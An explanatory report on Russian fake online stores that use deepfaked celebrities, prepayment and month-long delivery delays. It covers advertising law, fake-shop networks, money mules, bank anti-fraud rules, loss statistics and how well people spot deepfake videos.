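Deepfaked celebrities were advertising cheap electronics at least three years before the Russian warning. In October 2023, TikTok showed users an advertisement in which a deepfake of MrBeast, an American YouTuber, told them they were among 10,000 people who could get an iPhone 15 Pro for $2. MrBeast was a clever choice because he is famous for giving away expensive things. He warned his followers about the advertisement and asked whether platforms were ready for deepfakes. TikTok said it removed the advertisement within a few hours. Early in 2024, a deepfake of Jennifer Aniston made almost the same offer with MacBook laptops.

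A $2 payment earns little, so those fraudsters were probably after card details or further charges. The stores in the Russian warning ask for the full price, so they need a more believable offer. A buyer who might risk $2 on an implausible offer will think harder about spending 30,000 roubles.

Russia had a similar case in September 2021, when fraudsters advertised on Facebook with a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, offering investment bonuses. Most of the later cases, in nearby countries and further away, also involve investments. In Britain, advertisers spent more than £21,000 in one month on over 250 Meta advertisements with deepfakes of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to research that Which? cites.

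Moldova's police (Inspectoratul General al Poliției) gave a similar warning on 4 July 2025 in *Creșterea numărului de anunțuri sponsorizate cu conținut „deepfake” pe rețelele de socializare*. It concerns sponsored posts, so the police do say here that the fraudsters were paying for advertising. The posts showed politicians and other public figures promoting investments and sometimes fictitious products. People who clicked reached a website that collected their details, and someone soon phoned them, usually in Russian, and talked them into investing. The police recorded more than 300 cases in six months, with losses above 100 million lei. They were asking platforms and hosting companies every week to remove the material.

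That evidence is much firmer than anything in the Russian warning, but the cases and losses are from the investment scheme, and fictitious products are mentioned only briefly. The callers' use of Russian doesn't show where they were either, since many people in Moldova and its neighbours speak it.

The evidence that faked Russian celebrities were used to sell goods in 2026 consists mostly of general statements. Neither the cyber police nor Shcherbachenko named anyone. Viktor Ievlev, a security specialist, said before the November sales that fraudsters were attracting shoppers with celebrity deepfakes and using AI to copy the look of familiar stores, according to Life.ru's *Мошенники задействовали ИИ для развода россиян в сезон распродаж* (2026). Several sources, including Ievlev and Ozon, state as fact what the cyber police qualified with "may". Their statements make it more likely that such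 advertisements exist, but one saved advertisement with a recognisable celebrity and a named store would be stronger evidence than all of them.

### Where advertising may lawfully run in Russia

Russian law limits where honest advertisers can advertise. An April 2025 law, in force from 1 September that year, banned advertising on resources to which the state restricts access. At first the ban appeared not to cover the most popular foreign services, and Acsour's *Key changes to the advertising law from 1 September 2025* told businesses they could still advertise on WhatsApp, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok.

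That advice did not last, because the ban extends to any platform that Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, restricts. On 10 March 2026 the Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS), which enforces the advertising law, said it considered advertising on Telegram, WhatsApp and YouTube a violation, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. Bloggers and members of parliament objected. On 25 March FAS said it would not penalise advertising on Telegram and YouTube until the end of the year, according to Interfax's *Liability for advertising on Telegram, YouTube will not be applied* (2026).

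In early December 2026 the position was therefore as follows:

| Platform | Position of advertising |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Banned, with penalties |
| Telegram, YouTube | Unlawful in the view of FAS, but without penalties until 31 December 2026 |
| WhatsApp | On FAS's March list of violations; the announcement of the grace period did not name it |
| VK and other platforms without access restrictions | Allowed, if registered and marked |

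Russia has required online advertisements to be registered since September 2022. Advertisers or the companies that work for them send each advertisement to an authorised data operator, which issues an identifier and passes the details to a register run by Roskomnadzor. The advertisement must be marked with the word "advertising", the identifier and information about the advertiser. FAS Russia explains that the rules cover advertising posts in Telegram channels but not messages to specific users, so the private links that Nemkin described need no mark even when the sender is honest. A mark doesn't guarantee that the store will send the phone, because it shows only that somebody registered the advertisement.

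Advertisers kept using Telegram. Their budgets there rose by 11% between April and May 2026, and users clicked on ads more often, according to figures cited by Sarycheva (2026) in *Рекламодатели вернулись в Telegram*. Experts told her that MAX could not yet fully replace Telegram. CNews's *Цифровая платформа с госучастием для покупки золота будет продвигать себя в заблокированных Telegram и YouTube* (2026) reports that in October even a gold-buying platform set up on the government's orders planned to promote itself on Telegram and YouTube.

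Telegram is a plausible place for faked celebrity advertisements. It has around 90 million users in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Federal Anti-Monopoly Service Grants Grace Period on Telegram, YouTube Ad Ban* (2026), and fraudsters used its channels and closed chats in 2025 to promote false Wildberries earnings. But its use for these advertisements is an inference, and there is no known leak from Telegram, VK or Yandex to compare with Meta's documents.

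Penalties for advertising on Telegram and YouTube are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Advertising agencies expect part of the market to move into a "grey zone", according to RBC's *Рекламные агентства оценили последствия штрафов ФАС за рекламу в Telegram и YouTube* (2026). The fines are unlikely to deter people who already take money for phones they don't have. They could even help these sellers slightly, because a missing mark would no longer make a fake store stand out if honest shops also started advertising on these platforms without registering.

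## How the fake store takes payment and delays the complaint

Once a shopper clicks on the advertisement, the fraudsters need to collect the full price of the phone, and then need enough time to collect the same amount from many other people. Most parts of the offer described in the October warning help them get the payment. The promise of delivery within a month helps give them the time, and it may well earn them more than the faked celebrity does.

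### The price and the reason for it

A large discount gets people to consider a store they have never heard of. Electronics work well because many shops sell the same models and anybody can look up the usual price. A fake store can quote that price as its "old price" and doesn't need to invent a higher one, as a real shop would to exaggerate its discount. Everyday goods can work too. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026), a paper on software that searches for fake shops, cites a warning from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency about sites that pretended to sell cheap rice.

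A very low price is one of the best-known signs of fraud, and the ministry's lists of 21 and 31 October both include it, so the sellers give a reason for the price. An experiment in *Retail Sale Advertising, Perceived Retailer Credibility, and Price Rationale* (Bobinski, Cox and Cox, 1996) suggests that shoppers' view of a price cut may depend on the explanation that comes with it. The experiment was about ordinary retail sales, so it can't show how much an explanation helps a fraudster.

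The October warning lists two reasons fake stores give for their low prices, a big sale and "delivery from abroad". The second is more useful to the scammers because it also makes a month's wait sound normal and prepares the buyer to hear about trouble at customs. Many legitimate orders also arrive slowly from abroad, so none of this is suspicious by itself.

### Hurry and the celebrity

The sellers also want the shopper to pay before checking anything, and they allow only an hour to pay for goods they have a month to deliver. On 24 November the ministry said that fraudsters use countdown offers to rush shoppers into a decision, according to Vesti. Its list of 21 October also included pushy sales staff, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

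Experiments on scarcity give this tactic only mixed support. *Need for uniqueness moderates the effectiveness of different types of scarcity appeals* found that people distinguish between scarcity caused by limited supply and scarcity caused by high demand, even when the shortage is equally large. Limited supply did not always help sales. *Research on the negative effect of product scarcity appeals* reports an experiment with 100 people in which a scarcity message made them less willing to buy environmentally friendly products. Their average willingness was 2.26 with the message and 3.34 without it.

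A "two items left" notice may therefore put some shoppers off. But these experiments measured what people intended to buy, and they did not involve fraud. They mostly tested whether scarcity makes a product more attractive, while a fraudster also benefits if the shopper has no time to look up the store.

Research suggests that celebrity endorsement does not reliably help a seller. *The effectiveness of celebrity endorsements*, by Knoll and Matthes, combined 46 studies with 10,357 participants and found an overall effect of about zero, with wide variation. Male actors who suited the product improved people's attitudes by as much as 0.90 standard deviations, a large effect, while female models who did not suit it made attitudes worse. *A meta analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* found that influencers with large followings had more effect on the intention to buy, while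 those with smaller followings had more effect on engagement. This gives fraudsters a modest reason to imitate very famous people.

The zero may not mean much for fake stores, though. Endorsement research mostly measures whether a celebrity makes people like a product or brand more, and many people already want a new phone. The fake store lacks any sign that it is a real business, and a famous face may supply one, because viewers can assume that the celebrity or an agent checked who was paying. Averages also matter less to a store operator who needs only 20 buyers a day out of many thousands of viewers.

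The countdown and the celebrity may also strengthen each other's effect on buyers. *The impact of anchor characteristics on consumers' willingness to pay a premium*, a study of food sales on livestreams, argues that limited-time offers make buyers nervous, so they rely more on the presenter's judgement. This is plausible, but the study concerns real presenters selling real food, so it may not apply to AI-generated celebrities advertising fake stores.

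*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud they had experienced in 2020. The most common kind was purchase fraud, which means paying for something that never came or was a scam. It affected 10.5% of people. Of the 475 respondents who reported any attempt at purchase fraud, 282 had lost money. Phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into giving away passwords or card details, had only 35 victims among 558.

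The gap is partly due to unreported attempts. A person who deletes a phishing email usually knows what it was, but a person who scrolls past a fake store's advertisement may never find out it was fake, and so won't report it. This also suggests why the fraud works, since a fake store looks much like a real one at the moment of purchase. The survey covered dishonest private sellers as well as fake stores, and it did not test discounts, countdowns or celebrities separately.

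### Prepayment, the wait and the customs excuse

Prepayment is the only essential part of the scheme, because a seller with no phones to deliver earns nothing from customers who pay on receipt. Some sellers also try to get more than the price. According to Vesti, the ministry's list of 31 October described stores that offer neither courier delivery nor collection, demand advance payment for transport and send fake payment documents.

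The wait then determines how many people pay before anyone has a missing parcel to complain about. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fake store offers a phone worth 90,000 roubles for 54,000, takes 20 orders a day and promises delivery within 30 days. The money it collects is

$$M = p \times n \times T$$

where $p$ is the price, $n$ is the number of orders a day and $T$ is the number of days before buyers expose it.

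| When buyers expose the store | Orders | Money taken |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 days | 60 | 3.24 million roubles |
| After 30 days, when the first delivery falls due | 600 | 32.4 million roubles |
| After 40 days, if the customs excuse works for ten more | 800 | 43.2 million roubles |

A fake store can't easily make up for a short wait by making its other lies more convincing. If a better celebrity video doubled orders to 40 a day, a store that lasted three days would take 6.48 million roubles, a fifth of the 32.4 million that the ordinary video would bring in over 30 days. To take 32.4 million in three days, the store would need 200 orders a day.

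The wait also weakens complaints. During the first month, a buyer who becomes suspicious has only an order that isn't late yet to show the police or the bank, and nobody can honestly write in a review that the phone never came. When the first 20 orders become overdue, the other 580 are still within the promised delivery time. Those buyers' complaints will arrive gradually over the following month, and the sellers may be gone by then.

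This example overstates the fraudsters' likely earnings. Orders would not stay constant, advertising costs money, and a platform, a bank or an alert buyer could expose the store before any delivery is late. The cyber police gave no figures for how long such stores last. Whatever the exact numbers, the wait for delivery gives the store more time to profit from its other lies.

When buyers start to ask questions, the store blames customs for the delay to keep them waiting longer. Buyers can't easily check this excuse, and it fits the earlier story about foreign delivery. In the example, each extra day that the excuse keeps the first buyers quiet is worth 1.08 million roubles to the store.

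People are often slow to discover lies even without such delaying tactics. Junger and colleagues cite research in which people who recalled being lied to had discovered only 14.9% of the lies on the spot and 39.7% more than a week later, mostly through other people or physical evidence. When a buyer has paid for a phone in advance, the main physical evidence is that the parcel doesn't arrive, and the seller sets the delivery date. One person in the Dutch survey treated a two-week delivery time as a sign of fraud, but one respondent is not much evidence, and the same rule would wrongly flag many honest sellers.

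Fraudsters in Japan have used a different excuse to steal from buyers a second time. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues, 2025) describes sellers who told buyers that the product was out of stock and offered a refund through a payment app. The code they sent for the refund instead transferred the buyer's money to the sellers. The authorities reportedly counted about 5,500 cases and losses of more than 680 million yen, or roughly 124,000 yen per case.

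### Networks of fake stores

The simplest operation is one store with one celebrity video, but larger groups run thousands of stores, so losing one hardly affects them.

An early, well-documented example is BogusBazaar, a network of fake shops named by the German company Security Research Labs. In *BogusBazaar*, Marx (2024) counted more than 75,000 web domains, of which about 22,500 were active in April 2024. The shops mostly offered cheap branded shoes and clothes. Since 2021 the network had processed more than a million orders worth over $50 million, although the fraudsters took less than that because some payments failed. A core team ran the servers and software, and franchisees managed the shops. If a payment company blocked one payment page, the group could attach another without changing the shop. Some buyers first reached a fake payment page that stole their card details, showed an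 error and forwarded them to a working page, which charged them.

A later study, *SCAMMAGNIFIER* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at how such stores take payment. The researchers collected 1,155,237 shopping domains between May 2023 and June 2024 from a daily feed of new registrations. They waited 14 days after each registration, since many new sites are empty at first. They then ran the *Beyond Phish* classifier (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2023), which looks for signs of fraud in a site's content, address, registration record and social media links. It flagged 46,746 sites. The researchers checked 1,000 of these by hand and found that 23 were legitimate.

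Next, a program went through checkout on the flagged sites to find their merchant IDs, the codes payment companies use to identify sellers. It added a product to the basket, filled in an address and stopped at the payment page without paying. It completed this process on 41,863 sites. A fraudster can register a new web address in minutes, but getting a merchant ID requires business information, personal identification and a bank account.

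The program found 5,278 merchant IDs, including repeats. Most came from one payment company, which used its records to connect them to 14,394 domains. Ten IDs accounted for 54.55% of those domains, and the largest number linked to a single ID was 974. The paper reports that about a fifth of the sites took their first payment within ten days of registration, and 97.73% did so within a year. Its introduction wrongly describes the time from registration to first payment as the sites' lifespan.

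These results suggest that the fraudsters have another reason to delay complaints. If hundreds of stores share one merchant ID, disputes from a single store could make the fraudsters lose the account that all of them use. Bitaab and colleagues found that the sites kept their official refund rates low by repaying some buyers directly or giving them store credit, outside the payment company's system. They also found 263 sites that sent customers through a second domain before payment, probably to hide from the payment company where the sale began.

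The study's program failed to get a merchant ID from many sites, and the Russian stores may be like these. In a sample of 500 such sites, 46% accepted only card payments processed on the site's own servers, and 9% used unusual methods such as WhatsApp or direct payments. A store that asks for a transfer to a private person's card would not appear in the payment company's records.

Shimamura and colleagues studied 692,865 fake shopping sites aimed at Japan, hosted on 105,286 domains. The Japan Cybercrime Control Center had collected the sites between May 2022 and the end of 2024. The fraudsters had hacked ordinary websites so that search results led visitors to the fake shops. By connecting shops that shared email addresses or visitor-tracking accounts, the researchers identified 17 large groups, and the two largest had links to the refund scam.

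Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 shop domains shared only 36 internet addresses and two designs, which at first looked like six. This evidence is weaker because the shops use Sellvia, a legitimate service that provides ready-made stores, and its honest customers would also share designs and possibly servers. Malwarebytes, which sells software that blocks such sites, does not report any test purchases.

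How long any one shop lasts matters less to a network that can replace its shops every day than it does in the invented example. A long wait probably most helps a store that has spent heavily on advertising a single name, and anyone with only a few accounts for receiving money.

### Copied marketplaces and false customs officers

Some fraudsters use a known name instead of trying to make an unknown store look trustworthy. On 24 November, the ministry warned about copies of marketplace pages that promised discounts of up to 90% before New Year. Fraudsters posted links to the pages in chats for neighbours and parents, and used the pages to steal card details and passwords. Earlier that month, Prime reported the ministry's warning that fraudsters can also use such copies to steal messenger accounts, and then ask the victim's contacts for money from those accounts.

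A site that copies a real marketplace may not need to keep buyers waiting for a month, because a thief can use a stolen card or account at once. Software can also recognise a copy more easily, by comparing it with the original. A fake store under its own name has no original, which is one reason anti-phishing tools miss it. *Beyond Phish* found that Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of many browsers about dangerous sites, detected only 0.46% of the fraudulent shops and similar sites in the paper's collection.

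Belarus's State Customs Committee warned about an Instagram page that posed as an official customs account and ran targeted advertisements for smartphones, washing machines and refrigerators that it said had been confiscated. Buyers followed a link and paid 50% to 100% of the price in advance for home delivery, and then the sellers stopped replying. Similar Telegram channels had many subscribers and showed photographs of warehouses. The Committee explained that customs officers only seize goods, a court decides whether to confiscate them, and only approved organisations may sell confiscated goods.

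| Variant | Why the buyer trusts it | What the fraudsters take | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store in the October warning | Possibly a celebrity, with a reason for the discount | The full price | A wait of up to a month, then the customs excuse |
| Copied marketplace | A familiar name and design | Card details, passwords or messenger accounts | Thieves can use them immediately |
| False customs page | The authority of the state | 50–100% of the price | Silence |

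The Belarusian version explains the low price better than a sale does, since people expect confiscated goods to be cheap. Its official appearance can also make buyers trust the store, as the celebrity does, without any AI. But the sellers stopped replying and so lost the chance to delay complaints. A buyer who gets no answer is likely to become suspicious sooner than one who is told the parcel is at customs.

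### What AI adds to the store

AI can produce most of what a shopper sees after clicking. Which?'s consumer guide *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* lists product pictures, complete websites with text and checkouts, marketplace listings, reviews, and comments and likes from fake followers. It gives examples but does not measure how many fake stores use any of these.

AI-generated product pictures probably matter least for the stores in the Russian warning, because fraudsters can copy the good photographs that manufacturers publish of phones and washing machines. Generated pictures are more useful for selling a gadget that doesn't exist or "handmade" goods, which have no official photographs to copy.

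Scammers would benefit more from using AI to write the store's text. In a 2025 study, Bitaab and colleagues found the same pictures and wording on many fake stores, including "About us" pages with information from real businesses. This repetition helps investigators connect the stores. A language model can write a different company history for each store at almost no cost, which would remove that clue, but investigators could still look for shared merchant IDs and servers.

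Police in the Mogilev region of Belarus warn shoppers about formulaic, repetitive praise from bots and fake accounts. Which? describes AI-written reviews as chatty and informal, but with stock phrases and sometimes strange wording. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so odd language is becoming a less reliable sign of a fake review.

Fraudsters were already running the rest of the scam on a large scale without generative AI. The BogusBazaar network had been taking orders since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and set up its shops semi-automatically using ordinary website software with customised names and logos. AI makes each new shop cheaper and less like the last one, and it can put a celebrity in the advertisement. It adds little to the prepayment or the month's wait, which require only a payment form and a delivery date.

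## Where the money goes, how much is lost and how much is returned

Operators of fake stores prefer to receive money in an account that doesn't lead back to them. Many fraudsters use a money mule, known in Russia as a "dropper", whose bank account or card is used to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some droppers sell a card to a stranger and some forward the money themselves for a small cut, which has been a separate crime in Russia since July 2025.

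The cyber police did not describe how the stores in the October warning take payment. The ministry's list of 21 October includes a transfer to a private person's card as a danger sign, which suggests the use of money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. The large foreign networks seem to have relied more on merchant accounts.

### From the buyer to the cash machine

In the invented example of the 54,000-rouble phone, the buyer opens a banking app and sends the money through the Faster Payments System, a Bank of Russia service that moves money between banks within seconds, often using only the recipient's phone number. Whoever controls the mule's account then forwards the money to other cards or withdraws it. Banks can trace transfers between accounts but not banknotes, and the Bank of Russia's press service has said that fraudsters usually try to turn stolen money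 into cash to break the chain of payments, according to Kommersant's *Банки РФ в третьем квартале предотвратили операции мошенников на 2,2 трлн рублей* (2026).

Banks can interrupt this before the money leaves the buyer, when it reaches the mule, or when somebody tries to withdraw it.

The buyer's bank has the best chance of stopping the loss, because it still holds the money. Since July 2024, banks have had to suspend a transfer for two days if the recipient appears in the Bank of Russia's database of fraudulent transfers. A bank that completes the transfer early must refund the customer within 30 days. The central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that 60% of customers avoided the fraudsters during the pause, according to Interfax's *Large banks freeze around 300,000 transfers monthly* (2025). A year later, large banks were suspending about 330,000 transactions a month, according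 to Biznes Zhurnal's *Credit Fraud Falls by 40%* (2026).

The pause seems to work well when it applies, but it may not apply to a new fake store. The month's wait protects the mule's account as well as the store, because the database depends heavily on reports and the wait delays them. Unless the fraudsters have used the account for something else, it can stay out of the database for most of that month.

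Banks also look for suspicious features in the payment itself. www1.ru (2025) lists several that the Bank of Russia added from January 2026:

- a transfer of more than 200,000 roubles through the Faster Payments System, followed within a day by a payment to a third party
- a change of the phone number used for authorisation less than 48 hours before a transfer
- a login to the bank with unusual software or through a different telecom operator
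- an attempt to deposit cash at a machine with a digital card

These signs are much more typical of someone moving their savings at a caller's urging than of someone ordering a phone. The order is far below 200,000 roubles, and the buyer uses their own number and usual app. Banks must also check whether a payment is unusual for that customer, but people buy electronics often enough that a 54,000-rouble payment may not stand out.

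The mule's bank can see patterns that the buyer's bank can't, such as one person receiving the same sum from 20 strangers a day and withdrawing the cash soon afterwards. Since September 2025, banks have had to check cash machine withdrawals for fraud and limit a suspicious customer to 50,000 roubles a day for 48 hours. That slows a mule down, but fraudsters can spread the money over more cards. Even with the limit on every card, the invented store would need only about 22 cards to withdraw the 1.08 million roubles it takes each day.

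In February 2026 the Bank of Russia (2026) sent banks a recommended procedure for people in its database who want to refuse money from a fraudulent transfer and have it returned to the victim. This may suit people who didn't know what their account was being used for, but it doesn't work if a mule has already withdrawn the cash.

Stricter controls would catch more of these payments, but they would also stop more legitimate ones. Bank customers already complain mainly about refused transactions and account restrictions, RIA Novosti reported in November, although the Bank of Russia found that unjustified restrictions had become much rarer.

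Mikhail Mamuta, who heads the central bank's consumer protection service, thought a "second hand" service could be the most effective comprehensive protection, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia considers expanding self-restrictions to other banking operations unnecessary* (2026). Customers choose which kinds of payment somebody they trust must confirm. This might work well against fake stores, because an offer that "ends in an hour" is less persuasive if someone else has to approve the payment. But customers have to set it up beforehand, and those who do are probably careful already.

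### What a cheated buyer can do

A buyer who suspects fraud should contact the bank first and the police right afterwards, preferably the same day. The other steps depend on how the buyer paid and whether anyone can identify who received the money.

| Step | Time limit | Effect of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the bank | At once, and no later than the day after the bank's notice of the payment | The deadline has passed and the money has probably left the mule's account |
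| Report to the police | No short deadline for the buyer; police normally have 3 days to decide on a criminal case, which they can extend to 10 or 30 | The store, the advertisement and camera footage from the cash machine may be gone |
| Dispute a card purchase | Set by the card system | Often little, if the period starts on the promised delivery date |
| Sue the owner of the receiving account | Usually three years | Little in law, but the owner may have spent the money |

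The deadline for telling the bank works better for stolen cards than for fake stores. Most people get the bank's notice within seconds of paying, when a buyer still expects the phone to arrive. A late report is still worth making, because some money may be left in the mule's account and the report can help get that account into the database before somebody else pays.

Since October 2025 large banks have had to let customers report fraud in their mobile apps and receive an electronic statement for the police. The Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* for 2025 notes that many people who use this feature have lost small sums and had never gone to a bank or the police before. The buyer should also save the advertisement, the store's address, the messages and the recipient's details, preferably while the fraudsters are still claiming that the order is at customs, since they can delete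 the advertisement and the store at any time.

A bank usually has to refund a payment that the buyer made only if the recipient was already in the database and the bank failed to apply the required checks. Banks paid only 3.16 million roubles under this rule in 2025, about the amount lost in 170 average fraudulent transfers. The Bank of Russia attributes the low figure to banks' compliance, which may be right, but it also means that victims hardly ever get their money back under the rule.

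A buyer can dispute a payment, or request a chargeback, only if they paid a merchant by card. The buyer's bank then asks the merchant's bank to return the money because the goods never came. A transfer to a private person isn't a purchase under the card system's rules, even if the buyer typed in a card number to make it. This is probably one reason fraudsters ask for transfers.

International card systems commonly give buyers 120 days from the expected delivery date to dispute a charge for undelivered goods. But Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in 2022, and Mir, the national card system, has its own rules, so a buyer there would need to ask the bank for the current limit. A buyer who keeps accepting excuses about customs can miss even a long deadline.

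A buyer can sue the mule who owns the account without finding the store's operators, but this is slow. The buyer claims that the mule received the money without any legal basis and must return it. To sue, the buyer needs the mule's name and address, which often come from the police investigation. Many mules also have little money to pay with.

### What the Bank of Russia counts

The Bank of Russia publishes quarterly figures on transfers without voluntary consent, which it calls "authorised frauds" in English. One of its orders defines these as transfers made without the customer's consent, or with consent obtained by deception or abuse of trust. A payment to a fake store fits the second part, because the sellers got the buyer's consent by lying about the phone.

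From July to September 2026 there were 477,400 such transfers. Fraudsters took more than 7.2 billion roubles, and banks returned over 520 million, or 7.2% of the total, Lenta.ru reported. Banks stopped 15.7 million attempts to steal customers' money, down from 17.5 million in the previous quarter, according to Prime's *Банки в III квартале отразили 15,7 миллиона попыток похитить деньги у клиентов* (2026).

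Kommersant gives the total more precisely as 7.25 billion roubles, which makes the mean about 15,200 roubles per transfer. The mean loss per victim is higher, because someone who sends money to fraudsters five times counts as five transfers. The mean per transfer also covers both people and companies, and both small card thefts and the loss of someone's savings.

The Bank of Russia's tables for April to June 2026 show how much these losses vary. The means below are calculated from its totals for individuals.

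| How the money left | Transfers | Million roubles | Mean, roubles | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank cards | 237,030 | 1,303 | 5,500 | 13.3% |
| Faster Payments System | 129,055 | 2,741 | 21,200 | 2.1% |
| Bank accounts | 84,022 | 2,166 | 25,800 | 5.4% |
| E-wallets | 6,004 | 57 | 9,400 | 19.5% |
| Without opening an account | 1,764 | 252 | 143,000 | 0.0% |

The Faster Payments System accounted for 42% of the money that individuals lost, and banks returned almost none of it, so a buyer who pays a fake store this way is unlikely to get any money back. The share returned was about six times higher for card payments, but buyers who chose to pay a fake store by card may recover less than that. Some card thefts involve stolen details and no action by the customer, which gives those victims a stronger case for a refund.

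Banks also refunded individuals at a lower rate than companies. They returned 7% overall in that quarter, but the table's figures work out to about 5.5% for individuals and nearly 19% for companies. The summer rate of 7.2% therefore probably overstates what an ordinary buyer gets back. That rate is higher than the 5.9% for 2025 but lower than the 9.9% for 2024.

Whether fraud is growing depends on the measure. Losses in the third quarter were 11.3% lower than a year earlier, but the number of fraudulent transfers was about 4% higher than the 460,100 given in the Bank of Russia's *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025). The reporting feature in banking apps probably explains some of the increase, because people now report small thefts they used to ignore. Complaints to the central bank about cyber fraudsters fell by 34.1% over the first three quarters of 2026, but people who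 can report a theft in an app have less reason to write to the bank.

Banks stopped suspected fraud attempts worth about 2.2 trillion roubles, averaging about 140,000 roubles each. That is roughly 300 times what fraudsters actually took, but they probably wouldn't have stolen all of it if the banks hadn't intervened. The total may include repeated attempts to make the same transfer and honest payments that banks mistook for fraud. It shows that banks block a great deal, but it can't be used to work out what share of the money they keep from reaching fake stores.

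None of these tables has a line for fake stores. The bank divides losses by payment channel and attacks by type: social engineering (tricking people), phishing, malware, attacks that overload a system with traffic, and "other". The totals include a payment to a fake store if the buyer reports it and the bank records it as fraud, but nobody can separate it from the other recorded fraud.

The bank's figures on blocked websites have no category for a fake store that sells washing machines under its own name. Of the resources blocked at its initiative in 2025, 43% were phishing sites imitating banks and investment companies, 36% offered unlicensed financial services and 21% were financial pyramids, which adds up to 100%.

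The number of phishing domains the bank sent for blocking fell from 2,863 in the first quarter of 2026 to 266 in the second, while total losses fell by less than 1%. There may have been fewer phishing sites, or the bank may have found fewer of them.

### What the police count

The police count crimes instead of transfers. They registered 322,000 IT crimes from January to August 2026, 32% fewer than a year earlier, according to RIA Novosti's *В России две трети IT-преступлений в 2026 году составили мошенничества* (2026). Of these, 217,500 were remote thefts and frauds and more than 29,000 were drug crimes, so the total covers more than online fraud.

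ComNews' *МВД сообщило о снижении числа IT-преступлений за девять месяцев* (2026) reports that remote fraud fell by 28.9% and remote theft by 19.5% over nine months. All registered crime fell by 16.3% in the same period, so part of the decline isn't specific to the internet. The statistics can't show whether fake stores followed the trend. Such stores could have become more common while telephone fraud, for example, became much rarer.

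The police and central bank figures are hard to reconcile. The police put losses from remote theft in Moscow alone at 33 billion roubles over nine months, Vedomosti reported. The central bank's three quarterly totals add up to 22 billion for the whole country. Moscow has less than a tenth of Russia's population, so neither rounding nor the city's wealth can explain such a large difference.

The most likely explanation is that the police count losses that never appear as fraudulent transfers. The central bank describes callers who persuade people to move their savings to a "safe" account or hand over cash for safekeeping. If a victim withdraws the money and gives it to a courier, the bank may record an ordinary withdrawal. Each such case can involve millions of roubles, so a fairly small number could add up to more than many small transfers.

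Differences in how thefts are reported probably add to the gap. The central bank's published totals come from reports by banks and other payment companies, but some victims go only to the police. According to the Bank of Russia's *Anti-fraud measures* (2024), the police pass details of those thefts to the central bank's fraud database, but the losses may not enter the quarterly totals. The police may also register a crime months after the money left. Without figures for either explanation, it isn't possible to work out how much of the gap each one accounts for.

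The number of cases fits this explanation. Banks recorded about 159,000 fraudulent transfers a month in the first nine months of 2026. The police registered about 27,000 remote thefts and frauds a month in the first eight, roughly one for every six transfers. Some victims make several transfers, and many people who lose a few thousand roubles probably never go to the police. The police therefore seem to record fewer but much larger cases, and a buyer who loses 54,000 roubles could easily appear in the banks' figures but not in the police figures.

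### How large this scheme might be

Neither set of statistics counts fake stores or deepfakes separately, so the size of the scheme in the October warning is unknown. The statistics don't support attributing the 7.2 billion roubles, or any particular share of it, to faked celebrities.

The totals allow a rough check on how many very successful stores there could be. Individuals lost 6.56 billion roubles in the third quarter, or about 2.2 billion a month. The invented store took 32.4 million in its first month, so about 67 such stores would account for all the losses that banks recorded. Since most of that money surely went to other kinds of fraud, either there were probably far fewer stores of that size or many buyers never told their banks. Smaller stores could be much more numerous.

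UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts purchase scams separately from other fraud. It defines them as cases in which somebody pays in advance, by bank transfer, for goods or services that never arrive. In 2023 it recorded 156,516 cases, with losses of £85.9 million, or about £550 per case on average. They made up 67% of all cases in which fraudsters tricked people into sending a bank transfer, but only 19% of the money lost. The figures include dishonest private sellers as well as fake stores, and leave out card payments.

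In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 49,572 complaints in a wider category, "non-payment/non-delivery", with reported losses of $785 million. The category covers buyers who receive nothing or something worse than they ordered, and sellers who are never paid for goods they sent. The mean loss is almost $16,000, far more than the price of a phone, so a few large business losses may make up much of the total.

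The British definition is closer to the Russian scheme. If Russian fraud followed the same pattern, fake stores and dishonest sellers would account for many of the victims but a much smaller share of the money, though there is no Russian evidence that it follows this pattern.

British victims also have a much better chance of getting their money back than buyers in Russia, who usually bear the loss themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so a receiving bank that gives an account to a money mule bears part of the loss.

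## Which checks protect a buyer

Russian banks return so little of the money that buyers mostly have to protect themselves before they pay. A buyer can examine the video, the store or the terms of payment. The October advice covers the store and the payment but not the video. Experiments on deepfakes suggest that leaving out the video was sensible.

### Judging the video by eye

People miss many fakes from recent video generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, could tell real from fake in muted five-second clips of a person speaking. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake, but the volunteers didn't know the proportion. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two older collections, but only 52.6% of those from seven recent generators. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips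 in the new collection.

The paper describes the volunteers' 52.6% detection rate for fake clips as near chance, which slightly understates how well they did. Someone guessing would label real and fake clips as fake equally often, but the volunteers labelled only 24.0% of the real clips as fake, so they noticed some difference. Averaged over both kinds of clip, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

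A fraudster who wants to show a particular celebrity would probably start from a picture of that person, and fakes of this kind were the hardest to recognise. The volunteers recognised only 35% of the fakes that three downloadable generators made from the first frame of a real video. For one of the generators, LTX 2.3, the figure was 25.2%. The volunteers called real clips fake about as often, so they apparently couldn't tell LTX 2.3's output from real footage.

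Altered footage can also be hard to detect. The volunteers detected 45.3% of the clips made with LatentSync, the lip-sync method that VidDub's developers used for comparison, and 43.5% of those made with InSwapper, a face-swap program, although the second figure comes from only 46 answers.

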